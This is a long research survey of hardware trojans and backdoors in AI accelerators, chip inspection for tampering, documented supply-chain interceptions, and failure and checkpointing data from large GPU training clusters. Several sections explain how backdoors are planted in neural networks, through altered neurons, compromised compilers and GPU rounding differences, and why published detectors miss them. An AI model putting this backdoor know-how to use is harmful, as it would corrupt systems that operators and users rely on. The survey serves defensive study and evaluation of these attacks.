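*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines a slightly altered model with a hardware trojan designed to work with it, neither of which does much harm alone. The attacker alters the model so that one to three neurons produce unusually high activations when a small square appears in the picture. These activations don't affect the rest of the model, which still gives the right answer. A circuit in the chip detects them and raises the score of the attacker's chosen label.

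The circuit can be very simple because it compares only a few bits and doesn't have to store weights or recognise images. But the attacker must be able to alter both the chip and the model. The assumed attacker is a dishonest manufacturer that receives a customer's model and builds a specialised chip for it, and so has access to both. The manufacturer also needs ordinary images for calibration, and 100 were enough.

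The researchers tried the attack on networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs and two collections of general photographs. Once the trojan was active, every triggered image got the attacker's label with one altered neuron, and 93% to 100% did with three. Without the trojan, at most 0.6% of triggered images got that label. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 3 percentage points.

Amgain and colleagues, who presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, tested more defences than the other teams, but none of the nine published methods they tried for finding or removing backdoors in models worked. Even after a defender retrained or trimmed the model, the one-neuron attack succeeded every time and the three-neuron attack about nine times in ten.

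These failures are weaker evidence than they appear, because several of the detectors also failed on the ordinary software backdoor that the researchers used for comparison. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, which search for tampered models, missed it, and STRIP and BBCAL, the two detectors run with the trojan active, mostly missed it. IBD-PSC and TED caught it easily, but for the hardware attack the researchers tested them only on the model without the trojan, when there was no wrong answer to find. The experiments are strong evidence that inspecting the model alone is not enough, but they don't show whether a good detector could catch the attack on the running system.

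In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, says that tracking a model's internal behaviour during operation can be very effective against backdoors. The team ran no tests to find the circuit itself because it considered them impractical.

### FINN-Tro and the compiler

Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026), in *FINN-Tro*, insert the trojan while a compiler is turning the model into a circuit. The compiler, FINN, is open source and produces a new FPGA circuit for each trained network, so a corrupted version can add a trojan to whatever model the customer supplies. The attacker might be a rogue developer who can change the compiler but has no access to the customer's model or data.

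The trojan counts images and then tampers with the scores in the last layer. In the tests, it acted on every fifth image or on every image from the fifth onward. It raised or lowered one label's score, or swapped the scores of two labels.

The researchers report lost accuracy instead of the usual success rate, because the trigger is not part of the input. The loss ranged from 0.90 to 82.84 percentage points. In the worst case, a network for handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about what it would score by giving the same answer every time. A larger network for colour photographs fell from 84.19% to 10.00%. The trojan increased the number of one type of circuit element by up to 7.49% in the smaller design and up to 3.98% in the larger one.

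The only defence in the study is FINN's own check, which runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reaches five. A customer who ran a normal set of test images on the finished accelerator would have noticed most of these trojans immediately. But an attacker could set the counter to a million with little extra circuitry, and a test would then need more than a million inputs to reveal the trojan.

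The owner of an FPGA can load a clean configuration, so FINN-Tro in its present form is close to a software attack. The same technique in a compiler for custom chips would leave a permanent trojan in the chips.

### Attacks that need no particular model

An attacker who only wants to make a model perform worse needs to know much less about it. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, describes a trojan that requires neither the weights nor control of the compiler. It recognizes a chosen input image from the pattern of memory accesses and then reduces the network's accuracy.

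The wear-out attack in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* is even less selective, because the attacker cannot choose the wrong answer or the day it appears. Since A + B equals B + A, a foundry can swap the input wires of an adder without changing the sum. The swap changes which transistors are under electrical stress, so some slow down sooner and eventually deliver results too late. The choice of wires does not depend on the model, and the attack adds almost no circuitry. In simulations of four years of use, the average loss of accuracy was 51% for convolutional networks, which are often used for images, and 14% for transformers, the type of network behind language models.

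*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes a more targeted attack. Logic locking protects a chip against copying by making it work correctly only with a secret key. A dishonest foundry would look for a wrong key that makes the network mislabel one kind of input and leaves the others nearly unaffected. The foundry would not need to see the weights, but somebody would have to load the model onto the compromised chips.

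### What has run on a real chip

| Attack | Where it ran | Success rate | Clean accuracy | Added circuitry | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Software | 95–100% | Unchanged | Not measured | None |
| Warnecke and colleagues | FPGA | 78.15% with 30 weights | About 94%, same as clean quantized model | 0.24% | None |
| HAMLOCK (Amgain and colleagues) | Circuit designed for a 45-nanometre process, no chip made | 93–100% | Down by less than 3 points | Up to 0.1% of area | Nine, all aimed at the model |
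| FINN-Tro (Ahmed and colleagues) | FPGA | None reported; accuracy falls by 0.90–82.84 points | Unchanged until the counter acts | Up to 7.49% | FINN's own check |

None of these teams manufactured a trojan in custom silicon, and HAMLOCK's figures for area and power come from design software. The experiments by Warnecke and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues do show that the circuits work in real hardware, because they ran on FPGAs. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* reports six more FPGA trojans, which gradually corrupt the weights of a small image network and reduce its accuracy to as low as 15.2%. But the researchers controlled the configuration of these FPGAs themselves, so they did not have to get a circuit past a chip company's engineers or through a foundry.

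### From image classifiers to language models

A large chip makes a small trojan easier to hide. HAMLOCK's three-neuron circuit takes up about 100 square micrometres, and NVIDIA's H100 takes up about 814 square millimetres, roughly eight million times as much. Even putting a copy in each of the H100's 528 tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks, would add less than 0.01% to the chip's area.

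A larger model does not necessarily require a larger backdoor either. Warnecke and colleagues also tested their method in software, on a network that recognises 2,622 faces. Its last layer has over ten million weights, yet changing five of them gave the backdoor a 90% success rate.

That network still gives only one answer per picture. A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 entries, and every choice influences the next. A trojan that forced a single word could change "deny" to "allow" in a line of code, but at most other points it would produce an odd slip that a reader might notice. To make the model write subtly insecure programs, the trojan would have to fit its changes to the context, and it would probably have to make many more of them.

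None of the four main attacks has targeted a language model. Bhunia told Help Net Security in June 2026 that he expects HAMLOCK's trigger to work, with different payloads, for language models on FPGAs and custom chips, and that his team was working on this. Ahmed and colleagues mention other recent trojans that severely reduced the accuracy of transformer accelerators with very little extra circuitry. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists the weights, stored prompts and control logic of language-model accelerators as possible targets, but does not demonstrate an attack.

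Companies often update their models, but a backdoor can survive small changes to the weights. In software tests by Warnecke and colleagues, backdoors still had average success rates of 79% to 92% after further training had changed the model slightly. However, the trojan in that study finds weights by their memory addresses, so if new software arranged the same weights differently, the trojan would miss them until the attacker reprogrammed it. For a completely new model, the attacker would have to extract the weights and calculate the replacements again. While a model is still in training, its weights change at every step, so the attacker has no finished model to plan a backdoor for.

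An attacker has to know how the operator will round, or quantize, the weights. In one of Warnecke and colleagues' experiments, large changes to just 13 weights stretched the range of values so much that quantization altered 43,739 weights. A trojan would have had to replace almost the whole layer. Making smaller changes to more weights solved this, but an operator may run the same model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, which round the weights differently. HAMLOCK also depends on the number format. Its three-neuron version reads the exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size, and assumes a 32-bit format with eight exponent bits. Some 16-bit formats also have eight, but 8-bit and 4-bit formats have fewer, which leaves less room to separate an unusual activation from a normal one.

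A large language model may be split across several accelerators, and a data centre may run many copies of it. If only one copy in 1,000 runs on chips with an active trojan, about 1 request in 1,000 is at risk. A foundry could put the trojan into every chip, but with a design like Warnecke and colleagues', the attacker would still have to program enough of them. With HAMLOCK, the altered neurons and the final scores might be on different accelerators, in which case the trigger circuit on one chip would have to signal the payload circuit on another. Accelerators also process requests from many users together, so the payload would have to change the right one.

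GPUs are a further complication because any of a GPU's many arithmetic units may calculate a given neuron. Amgain and colleagues exclude GPUs from their study. For other accelerators that run several models, they suggest that the attacker could use the chip vendor's compiler to assign the altered neurons to the compromised units. The attacker would then need to control the vendor's software as well as its hardware.

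### The need for an accomplice

An AI company that runs its own model on purchased accelerators does not normally send the weights to the foundry. To use HAMLOCK against such a company, a dishonest foundry would need an insider or an intruder who can alter the model. That person could plant an ordinary backdoor in the weights without a modified chip.

The trojan is worth adding only if it is more likely to get into the company's chips than an ordinary backdoor is to pass the company's checks. As an invented example, suppose the accomplice has a 1 in 50 chance of altering the model, and the checks miss 1 in 10 ordinary backdoors. The software attack then has a 1 in 500 chance of success. If HAMLOCK passes every check but the trojan has only a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the right chips, the combined attack has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The comparison reverses for a customer who hands a model to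 a dishonest maker of custom chips, because that manufacturer can make both changes itself.

Someone who can alter a model can make a backdoor depend on the hardware without tampering with the hardware. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues use the fact that different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. One calculation whose exact answer is 1 came out as 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100. The researchers altered image classifiers so that these differences changed the label of a chosen picture on one type of GPU but not on another. This worked in more than 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of devices, and the models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. A company that tested such a model on one type of GPU and ran it on another could miss the backdoor.

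The method works only for individual pictures chosen in advance, and its success rate falls as the attacker adds more pictures. Möller and colleagues tested only image models and found some defences that helped. Still, someone with access to the model could use the method to hide a backdoor with far fewer resources than corrupting a foundry would take.

The programmable trojan of Warnecke and colleagues also requires someone inside the data centre who can read the weights and load data into the chips. By then the attacker has stolen the model, and may be able to change the weights or the software around them directly. The trojan's remaining advantage is that it survives checks of the weights file and a clean installation of the software.

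An attacker who only wants to make the arithmetic less reliable needs no accomplice and no knowledge of the model, so the wear-out attack would be the easiest of these to transfer to data-centre GPUs. Its effects would also be hard to distinguish from accidental errors in chips that haven't been sabotaged.

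## Inspecting chips for tampering, and what has been found so far

An operator who suspects a trojan could run the chip on a great many inputs and watch for a wrong answer. Whether this works depends mostly on the length of the trigger. If the trigger is one particular pattern of *n* bits, and the operator tries *r* random patterns per second, the average time before the trojan activates is

T = 2ⁿ / r

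At a million tests a second, finding a 32-bit trigger takes about 72 minutes on average, and finding a 64-bit trigger takes roughly 585,000 years. An attacker can double the tester's work by adding one bit to the trigger, which requires only a little more circuitry.

Even these figures hold only if the operator notices when the trojan acts. A payload that copies data or weakens encryption may go unnoticed because it can leave every answer correct.

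Chip makers have a more direct test, the scan chain, an extra path that connects the chip's internal registers so that a tester can load values and read the results. It is good at finding manufacturing defects, but a malicious circuit can detect a scan and behave correctly until it ends, as the engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang explains in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*. Buyers can rarely use the scan chain because makers keep the test patterns secret and often disable the chain before they sell the chip.

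### Why a chip is harder to check than a program

In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, Huang compares chips with open-source software. Almost nobody reads all the code they run, but experts can audit a program and publish its hash, a short value computed from the whole file. If anyone changes the file, the hash changes too. A user's computer can check the hash just before running the program, which leaves an attacker very little time to alter the program afterwards.

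There is no equivalent for a chip. To examine every transistor, an inspector normally has to take the chip apart, which makes it unusable. The buyer therefore has to rely on an inspection of a different chip, or on one done elsewhere before delivery. Before the chip reaches the buyer, couriers, customs officers and warehouse workers can all get access to it. An attacker could also buy a device, tamper with it and return it to the shop in its original box. Publishing the chip's design doesn't solve this, because the buyer still can't confirm that the chip matches it.

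Inspecting a sample of machines can easily miss rare tampering. If an attacker alters one server in 1,000, an inspector who takes 100 of them apart will miss it nine times out of ten. *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, a talk Huang prepared with Cross and Marble, describes a batch of 1,000 circuit boards of which about 3% failed their tests. The chips on the failed boards were engineering samples, and somebody had removed their "ES" markings and mixed them with normal chips to make money.

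The argument about samples is strongest for tampering with individual machines. If a foundry altered its masks, destructively inspecting a single chip could reveal the trojan, unless the foundry used those masks for only part of the production.

### What tampering costs and what it takes to find

Huang ranks physical attacks by how hard they are to carry out and how hard they are to detect. The cheapest take seconds and cost a penny, while others take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to his *Supply Chain Security Talk*. The table combines Huang's 2019 estimates with the detection levels in his 2024 slides, *IRIS*. Two of the estimates come from a record in d'Antoine's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022).

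| Attack | Cost to the attacker | What detection takes |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a different chip under a false label | Low enough for ordinary fraud | Tools under $1,000 |
| Add a second chip inside the package, connected by fine wires | Low tens of thousands of dollars | X-rays, which may show only slightly longer wires |
| Slip a very thin chip between a chip and its board | Mid hundreds of thousands of dollars | Nearly undetectable |
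| Sell a network chip with an extra block of circuitry | Under $300,000 | Tools for $1,000–10,000 |
| Add 10 to 100 logic cells to a processor | No estimate | Tools for $10,000–100,000 |
| Edit a foundry's masks | No estimate | Tools over $1 million, or new methods |

Adding a chip inside a package is cheap because factories routinely put several chips in one package, as in memory cards. Huang found a used machine for attaching the wires, priced at $7,000. He sees no essential connection between how hard an attack is to carry out and how hard it is to detect, so a buyer can't assume that a cheap attack will be easy to find.

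These are one engineer's estimates, and they mostly cover the technical work. An attacker may also have to bribe a factory worker and make sure the altered part reaches the right customer. A foreign intelligence service could find this harder than making the part.

Inspecting a circuit board for added chips is slow. d'Antoine describes one assessment in which each board had about 76 parts that might contain active circuitry. The inspectors, who each had 10 to 15 years of relevant experience, took roughly 950 X-ray images per board and analysed every image twice.

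### Comparing a chip with its design

Inspectors can look for changes inside the silicon by photographing the chip and comparing the images with its design files. Most digital circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one job, such as inverting a signal. The design files record which type of cell belongs in each position.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), tested how well this works on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. The red team could not add trojans to finished chips, so it altered the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and file. For each chip, it replaced working cells in the file at ten random positions, some with filler and others with different working cells.

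The blue team did not know where the changes were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the cells, then photographed them with a scanning electron microscope. Software lined up the pictures with the design file, cropped the image of each cell and compared it with a reference picture of the same cell type.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
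|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. Dust caused some of these. On the smallest chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team suggested that a clean room and a better microscope would help.

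The result is encouraging for small chips, but an AI accelerator is far larger. The team photographed just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip, while NVIDIA's H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100, and the same error rate per square millimetre would produce around 300,000 false alarms. Microscopes designed for chips could be much faster, but the H100's transistors are smaller than those on any of the four test chips, so the images would need more detail.

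### Cells that look the same

Better pictures will not solve the whole problem. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the published images to find out whether the three misses came from blurred pictures or from the cells themselves. They concentrated on vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. For each type of cell they combined 50 examples, which removed most of the noise, and then scored the similarity of two types as

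S = matching vias / all distinct vias in the two cells

If two cells have 16 distinct vias in total and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the vias are in the same places, so the method cannot tell the cells apart.

The improved method found all 40 planted changes. It also reduced false alarms on three of the chips but produced more on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright spots in the images looked like vias.

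But the red team had chosen its changes at random, and a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. In the 28-nanometre library (the set of cells available to designers), Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cell types with different functions and a similarity score of 1. The 40- and 90-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. In most of the closest pairs, the two cells do opposite things, such as one passing a signal on unchanged and the other inverting it.

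The researchers used such pairs to add a trojan to the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chips. The trojan is always active, so any program that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. A version that stayed idle until triggered would need many more changes.

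Chip designers can defend against this with little overhead. Dorschel and colleagues set the design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

The researchers expect the problem to get worse as chip features shrink. That is plausible, but they studied only one library at 28 nanometres and none from the newer generations used for AI accelerators.

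### What a buyer can and cannot inspect

A buyer who wants to use this method needs the design files and at least one chip to destroy. An AI company can afford to lose a GPU, but NVIDIA does not normally give customers its layouts. The chip's designer has the files and can take chips from each production batch. Most buyers would therefore have to ask the designer about imaging, which won't help those who distrust the designer.

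Even a designer with perfect pictures of the cells would miss some changes. An attacker can alter a transistor's doping, the chemical treatment that determines how it conducts, without changing its shape. Huang (2023) says in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that most forms of inspection, including ordinary electron microscopy, cannot detect this. Special methods can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip. Pictures of the cells also leave out the wiring above them, so a designer would probably miss the wear-out attack that swaps the inputs of an adder.

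Two kinds of imaging leave the chip intact. One is an X-ray technique that can map individual transistors, but it requires a particle accelerator the size of a building and takes about three hours to image 20 cubic micrometres. The other is Huang's method, which uses infrared light because silicon is transparent to it. A modified camera photographs the circuits through the back of a chip that is already on its board, and a basic set-up costs less than €300.

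The wavelength of infrared light limits the detail in the pictures. On a 130-nanometre chip, Huang can roughly count the logic gates. On a 22-nanometre chip, he can rule out additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). He proposes combining the pictures with a scan-chain test, since a trojan that faked the test results would need extra gates that might show up in the pictures. For the most advanced chips, he thinks reliable detection may require a test so complex that a trojan would need hundreds of gates to fake the answers. The trigger circuit in HAMLOCK, the trojan that works with an altered model, takes up about as much area as a hundred simple gates, so infrared pictures alone would probably not reveal it.

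Inspectors can also measure a chip's power use instead of imaging it, because an added circuit draws a little power. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for screening chips this way, from the outside and without access to the design. This method is worse than imaging at locating the added circuit, and it may need more chips or more elaborate analysis to limit false alarms. But it is cheap enough to use routinely, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend it alongside physical inspection.

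### Tampering on the public record

The best-documented cases involve goods in transit. A June 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by Edward Snowden, describes how the agency intercepted routers and servers being shipped from the United States to foreign customers. Staff installed surveillance tools, resealed the boxes with a factory seal and sent them on, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers*. Cisco routers meant for Syria were among the intercepted goods. The Intercept (2014) reported that other leaked documents refer to "physical subversion" by NSA agents in China, Germany and South Korea.

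This is strong evidence that a capable state will tamper with computer equipment, and that a factory seal is little proof that equipment is untouched. It is much weaker evidence of hidden circuits in chips, because the agency could have achieved the same result with altered firmware or an extra part, and neither requires a foundry's help.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers with NVIDIA and AMD chips, to find out whether smugglers were diverting them to China. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that most trackers were in the packaging, but some were inside Dell and Super Micro servers. Some were as large as a smartphone. The authorities used them only for selected shipments under investigation (Fortune, 2025). The trackers did not alter the chips, but whoever installed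 them inside a server could have added something else.

The most famous accusation of tampering during manufacture is still unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. The chips were supposedly not much larger than a grain of rice and connected to the management controller, which supposedly let them alter the operating system. Bloomberg said the attack had reached almost 30 US companies, including Apple and Amazon.

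Bloomberg based the story on more than 100 interviews and said 17 sources had confirmed the hardware manipulation and other parts of the attacks, according to NBC News' *Supermicro says investigation found no evidence of 'malicious hardware' reported by Bloomberg*. The companies denied it. Supermicro also cites the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, who said they had seen no evidence for it. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had examined its motherboards, including the types named in the article, and found nothing malicious. According to Fortune (2018), Supermicro did not release the firm's full report.

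The attack was technically possible, since the researcher Trammell Hudson has shown how a small implant could replace an ordinary component on the connection between a motherboard's flash memory and its management controller. But no altered board seems to have become available for independent examination, which seriously weakens a story about equipment at dozens of companies. The audit is only moderate evidence against the story, because Supermicro commissioned it and the auditors could not test every board. The story therefore looks doubtful, although hardware tampering in general is a real danger. The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* reached a similar conclusion from classified documents about Chinese supply-chain operations.

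As of late 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a production AI chip. China's accusation against the H20 remains unproven, and researchers built or simulated the trojans in their papers themselves.

### How much an empty record proves

The absence of confirmed trojans is reassuring only if someone would probably have found one and published the discovery. Huang doubts both. In his 2024 slides, he writes that the public checks little more than the label, while a few industries look for large added blocks and academics study smaller changes. Companies that inspect their chips do not disclose problems, because disclosure would be bad for business. An intelligence agency might also keep a discovery secret to watch the attacker or use the trojan itself.

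Suppose a buyer thinks a chip has a 1% chance of containing a trojan. If inspectors would have only a 1 in 200 chance of finding and publishing such a trojan, the lack of a report lowers the buyer's estimate from 1% to about 0.995%. If they would have a 9 in 10 chance, the lack of a report lowers it to about 0.1%.

How likely a trojan is to be found and publicly reported depends on what it does. A trojan that regularly sent data out of many companies' networks would create traffic that defenders could notice without opening a chip, while one that waited for a war might leave nothing to notice. The lack of published cases is therefore better evidence against widespread, active trojans than against rare or dormant ones.

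Some people would also have good reason to publicise a trojan. A researcher who found one in a popular GPU would become famous, and the Chinese government would gain a strong argument against American chips. Secret programmes also sometimes leak, as the NSA's interceptions did. But exposure can take a long time. In 1984 the NSA discovered Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters at US diplomatic offices in the Soviet Union, and some had been there for about eight years. A modern chip is much harder to take apart than a typewriter, and NVIDIA's first H100s reached customers only in 2022.

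## Measuring crashes and silent errors in large clusters

Accidental faults, unlike trojans, are common enough to measure. Most stop the machine or raise an error, so the operator of a large cluster can calculate their rate from its logs. Others produce wrong results without warning, and researchers have only recently measured how often this happens in AI training and how much harm it does.

### The Llama 3 failure log

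Meta published the best-known failure log in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The log covers 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 language model, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Training stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these interruptions, for instance to update firmware, and the other 419 were unexpected.

There were so many interruptions because a single failure can stop the whole job. Each GPU does a share of every training step and then waits for the others.

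| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU main memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Memory inside the GPU chip | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
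| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU cooling contact or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Other, including disks and power supplies | 16 | 3.8% |

The shares in this table come from the counts, because the published percentages contain a mistake. The paper gives faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the interruptions, but 148 of 419 is 35.3%. The same mistake lowers its figure for all GPU problems to 58.7%, although 268 of 419 is 64%.

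Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Based on the counts, GPUs, other server parts and unplanned maintenance together account for 77%, and including switches and cables raises the share to 85%. By any of these definitions, hardware stopped this job several times as often as software bugs did.

Despite the interruptions, more than 90% of the time went into useful training, and automatic systems handled all but three interruptions without much human help. The log leaves out some hardware trouble, though. A GPU that slows down but keeps working can hold up thousands of others without causing an interruption, and the six cases of silent corruption are only the ones somebody noticed.

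### From a log to a failure rate

The 54 days are 1,296 hours, so

time between interruptions = 1,296 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours

GPU-hours per interruption = 1,296 × 16,384 / 419 ≈ 50,700

If the rate per GPU stays the same, a cluster of *N* GPUs has an interruption every 50,700/*N* hours on average. At 100,000 GPUs, that is about every half hour.

Counting only the 268 GPU problems gives one per 79,000 GPU-hours, or about nine years. The figure of 50,700 hours, or about six years, doesn't measure how long a GPU lasts, because the 419 interruptions it counts include software bugs and broken cables. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar mistake when it cites Meta's log for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure matches all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

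Other clusters have had very different rates. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on only 1,024 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. The table converts these figures to the same unit, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

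| Job | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 GPUs (*TrainMover*) | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| 16,384 GPUs (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3.1 hours | 50,700 |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.6 hours | 83,500 |
| 100,000 GPUs, estimated (Salpekar and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The rates differ by a factor of ten, although all four come from the same company. Larger clusters do not always do worse per GPU, but extrapolating from a smaller cluster is risky. At the rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail every 50 minutes rather than every 18. The difference may be partly due to newer equipment and a network that connects several buildings.

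*LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week in a much smaller project, the development of a 65-billion-weight model on a cluster of 480 GPUs. This fits the Llama 3 rate quite well. At one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours, a job on 480 GPUs should have one every 4.4 days.

The causes of interruptions also change over time. In an earlier version of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, faulty GPU computation was the main cause. In the later version, it caused only 50 of 678 interruptions, after Meta had fixed particular faults and aggressively removed malfunctioning GPUs. GPU memory was then the leading cause, with 155. Devices attached through PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, caused another 122, partly because of a firmware bug that prevented disks from saving data. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of the interruptions to hardware, but firmware bugs count as software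 here, so hardware's share should be somewhat lower.

### How often to save

When a job stops, the GPUs lose whatever they have calculated since the last saved copy of the model, known as a checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss, but training may have to pause for each save. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* derives the best compromise. If saving takes time *c*, the job saves after every interval *t*, and failures come every *M* on average, then

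share of time lost = *c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work that the job must repeat, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

best interval = √(2 × *c* × *M*)

share of time lost at that interval = √(2*c*/*M*)

Suppose saving takes 30 seconds. At Llama 3's scale, *M* is about 11,100 seconds, so the job should save every 14 minutes and would lose about 7% of its time. The table also shows results for a save of 2.5 seconds, Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.

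| Time to save | Number of GPUs | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 16,384 | 13.6 minutes | 7% |
| 30 seconds | 100,000 | 5.5 minutes | 18% |
| 2.5 seconds | 16,384 | 3.9 minutes | 2% |
| 2.5 seconds | 100,000 | 1.6 minutes | 5% |

The share of time lost grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, so a cluster six times as large loses about two and a half times the share. It also grows with the square root of the time each save takes, so faster saving reduces it. This approximation holds only when saving takes much less time than the average gap between failures.

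### What a restart costs

The rule leaves out the time needed to restart the job, which can exceed all the lost time it counts. Epoch AI roughly estimates that loading a saved copy of Llama 3 took five minutes. With a failure every 3.1 hours, loading alone would take up 2.7% of the time, more than the 2% in the table.

Restarts take much longer in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on almost 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work to speed it up. Setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with the usual 20 seconds. If a failure comes every 18 minutes and each restart takes 10, only 8 minutes in 18, or 44%, are left for training.

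Their solution is to divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts, while the others keep training. The restarted group then copies the current model from a healthy group. It contributes zero to the sum of all the groups' results for the step it missed, so it ends up with the same model as the rest.

This cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3, and the researchers calculate that it would raise useful training time to 80%. They measured the delay in a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs, because such tests are very expensive. To check that losing groups does not harm the model, they extrapolated from experiments on 256 GPUs, which is weaker evidence.

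Ordinary restarts are good enough at moderate scale. Meta's 32,000-GPU job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, and Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines when finding the faulty one would take too long.

### Whether failures will stop scaling

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. With Llama 3's checkpoint saving time, a cluster would need about 70 million GPUs before the average time between failures fell to the time needed to save one checkpoint. Saving to the memory of other GPUs instead of to disk would take about 0.3 seconds and raise that number to about 560 million. For larger models, which would suit such clusters better, the calculated limit is at least 94 billion GPUs.

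Copies in memory can also be lost if the GPUs holding them fail together. By Epoch AI's formula, a 1,000-GPU job with two copies would lose both about once in 32,000 runs of 60 days. (The article gives once in 533 runs, which does not follow from its own numbers.) A third copy would make losing every copy far rarer. The formula applies only if GPUs fail independently, so it does not cover a fire or power cut, and Epoch AI accepts that operators would still need copies in distant storage. If each repair took a day, a million-GPU cluster would need about 480 spare servers, less than half a percent of the total.

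A job would lose nearly all its time at well below 70 million GPUs, so that figure is not a practical limit. With a 2.5-second save, the loss reaches 20% at 1.4 million GPUs, not counting restarts. Meta's experience shows that restarts can waste more than half the time of a 100,000-GPU job that uses ordinary methods, but Meta found a way to recover most of that time. This supports Epoch AI's broader point that failures make large training runs more expensive and harder to engineer, but that there is no good evidence they will make such runs impossible.

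### How a chip gives a wrong answer silently

Silent data corruption usually comes from a defect in a particular chip, caused by manufacturing or aging. Tests may miss the defect because it appears only at certain temperatures, under heavy load or with certain numbers. Radiation is a comparatively rare cause at ground level.

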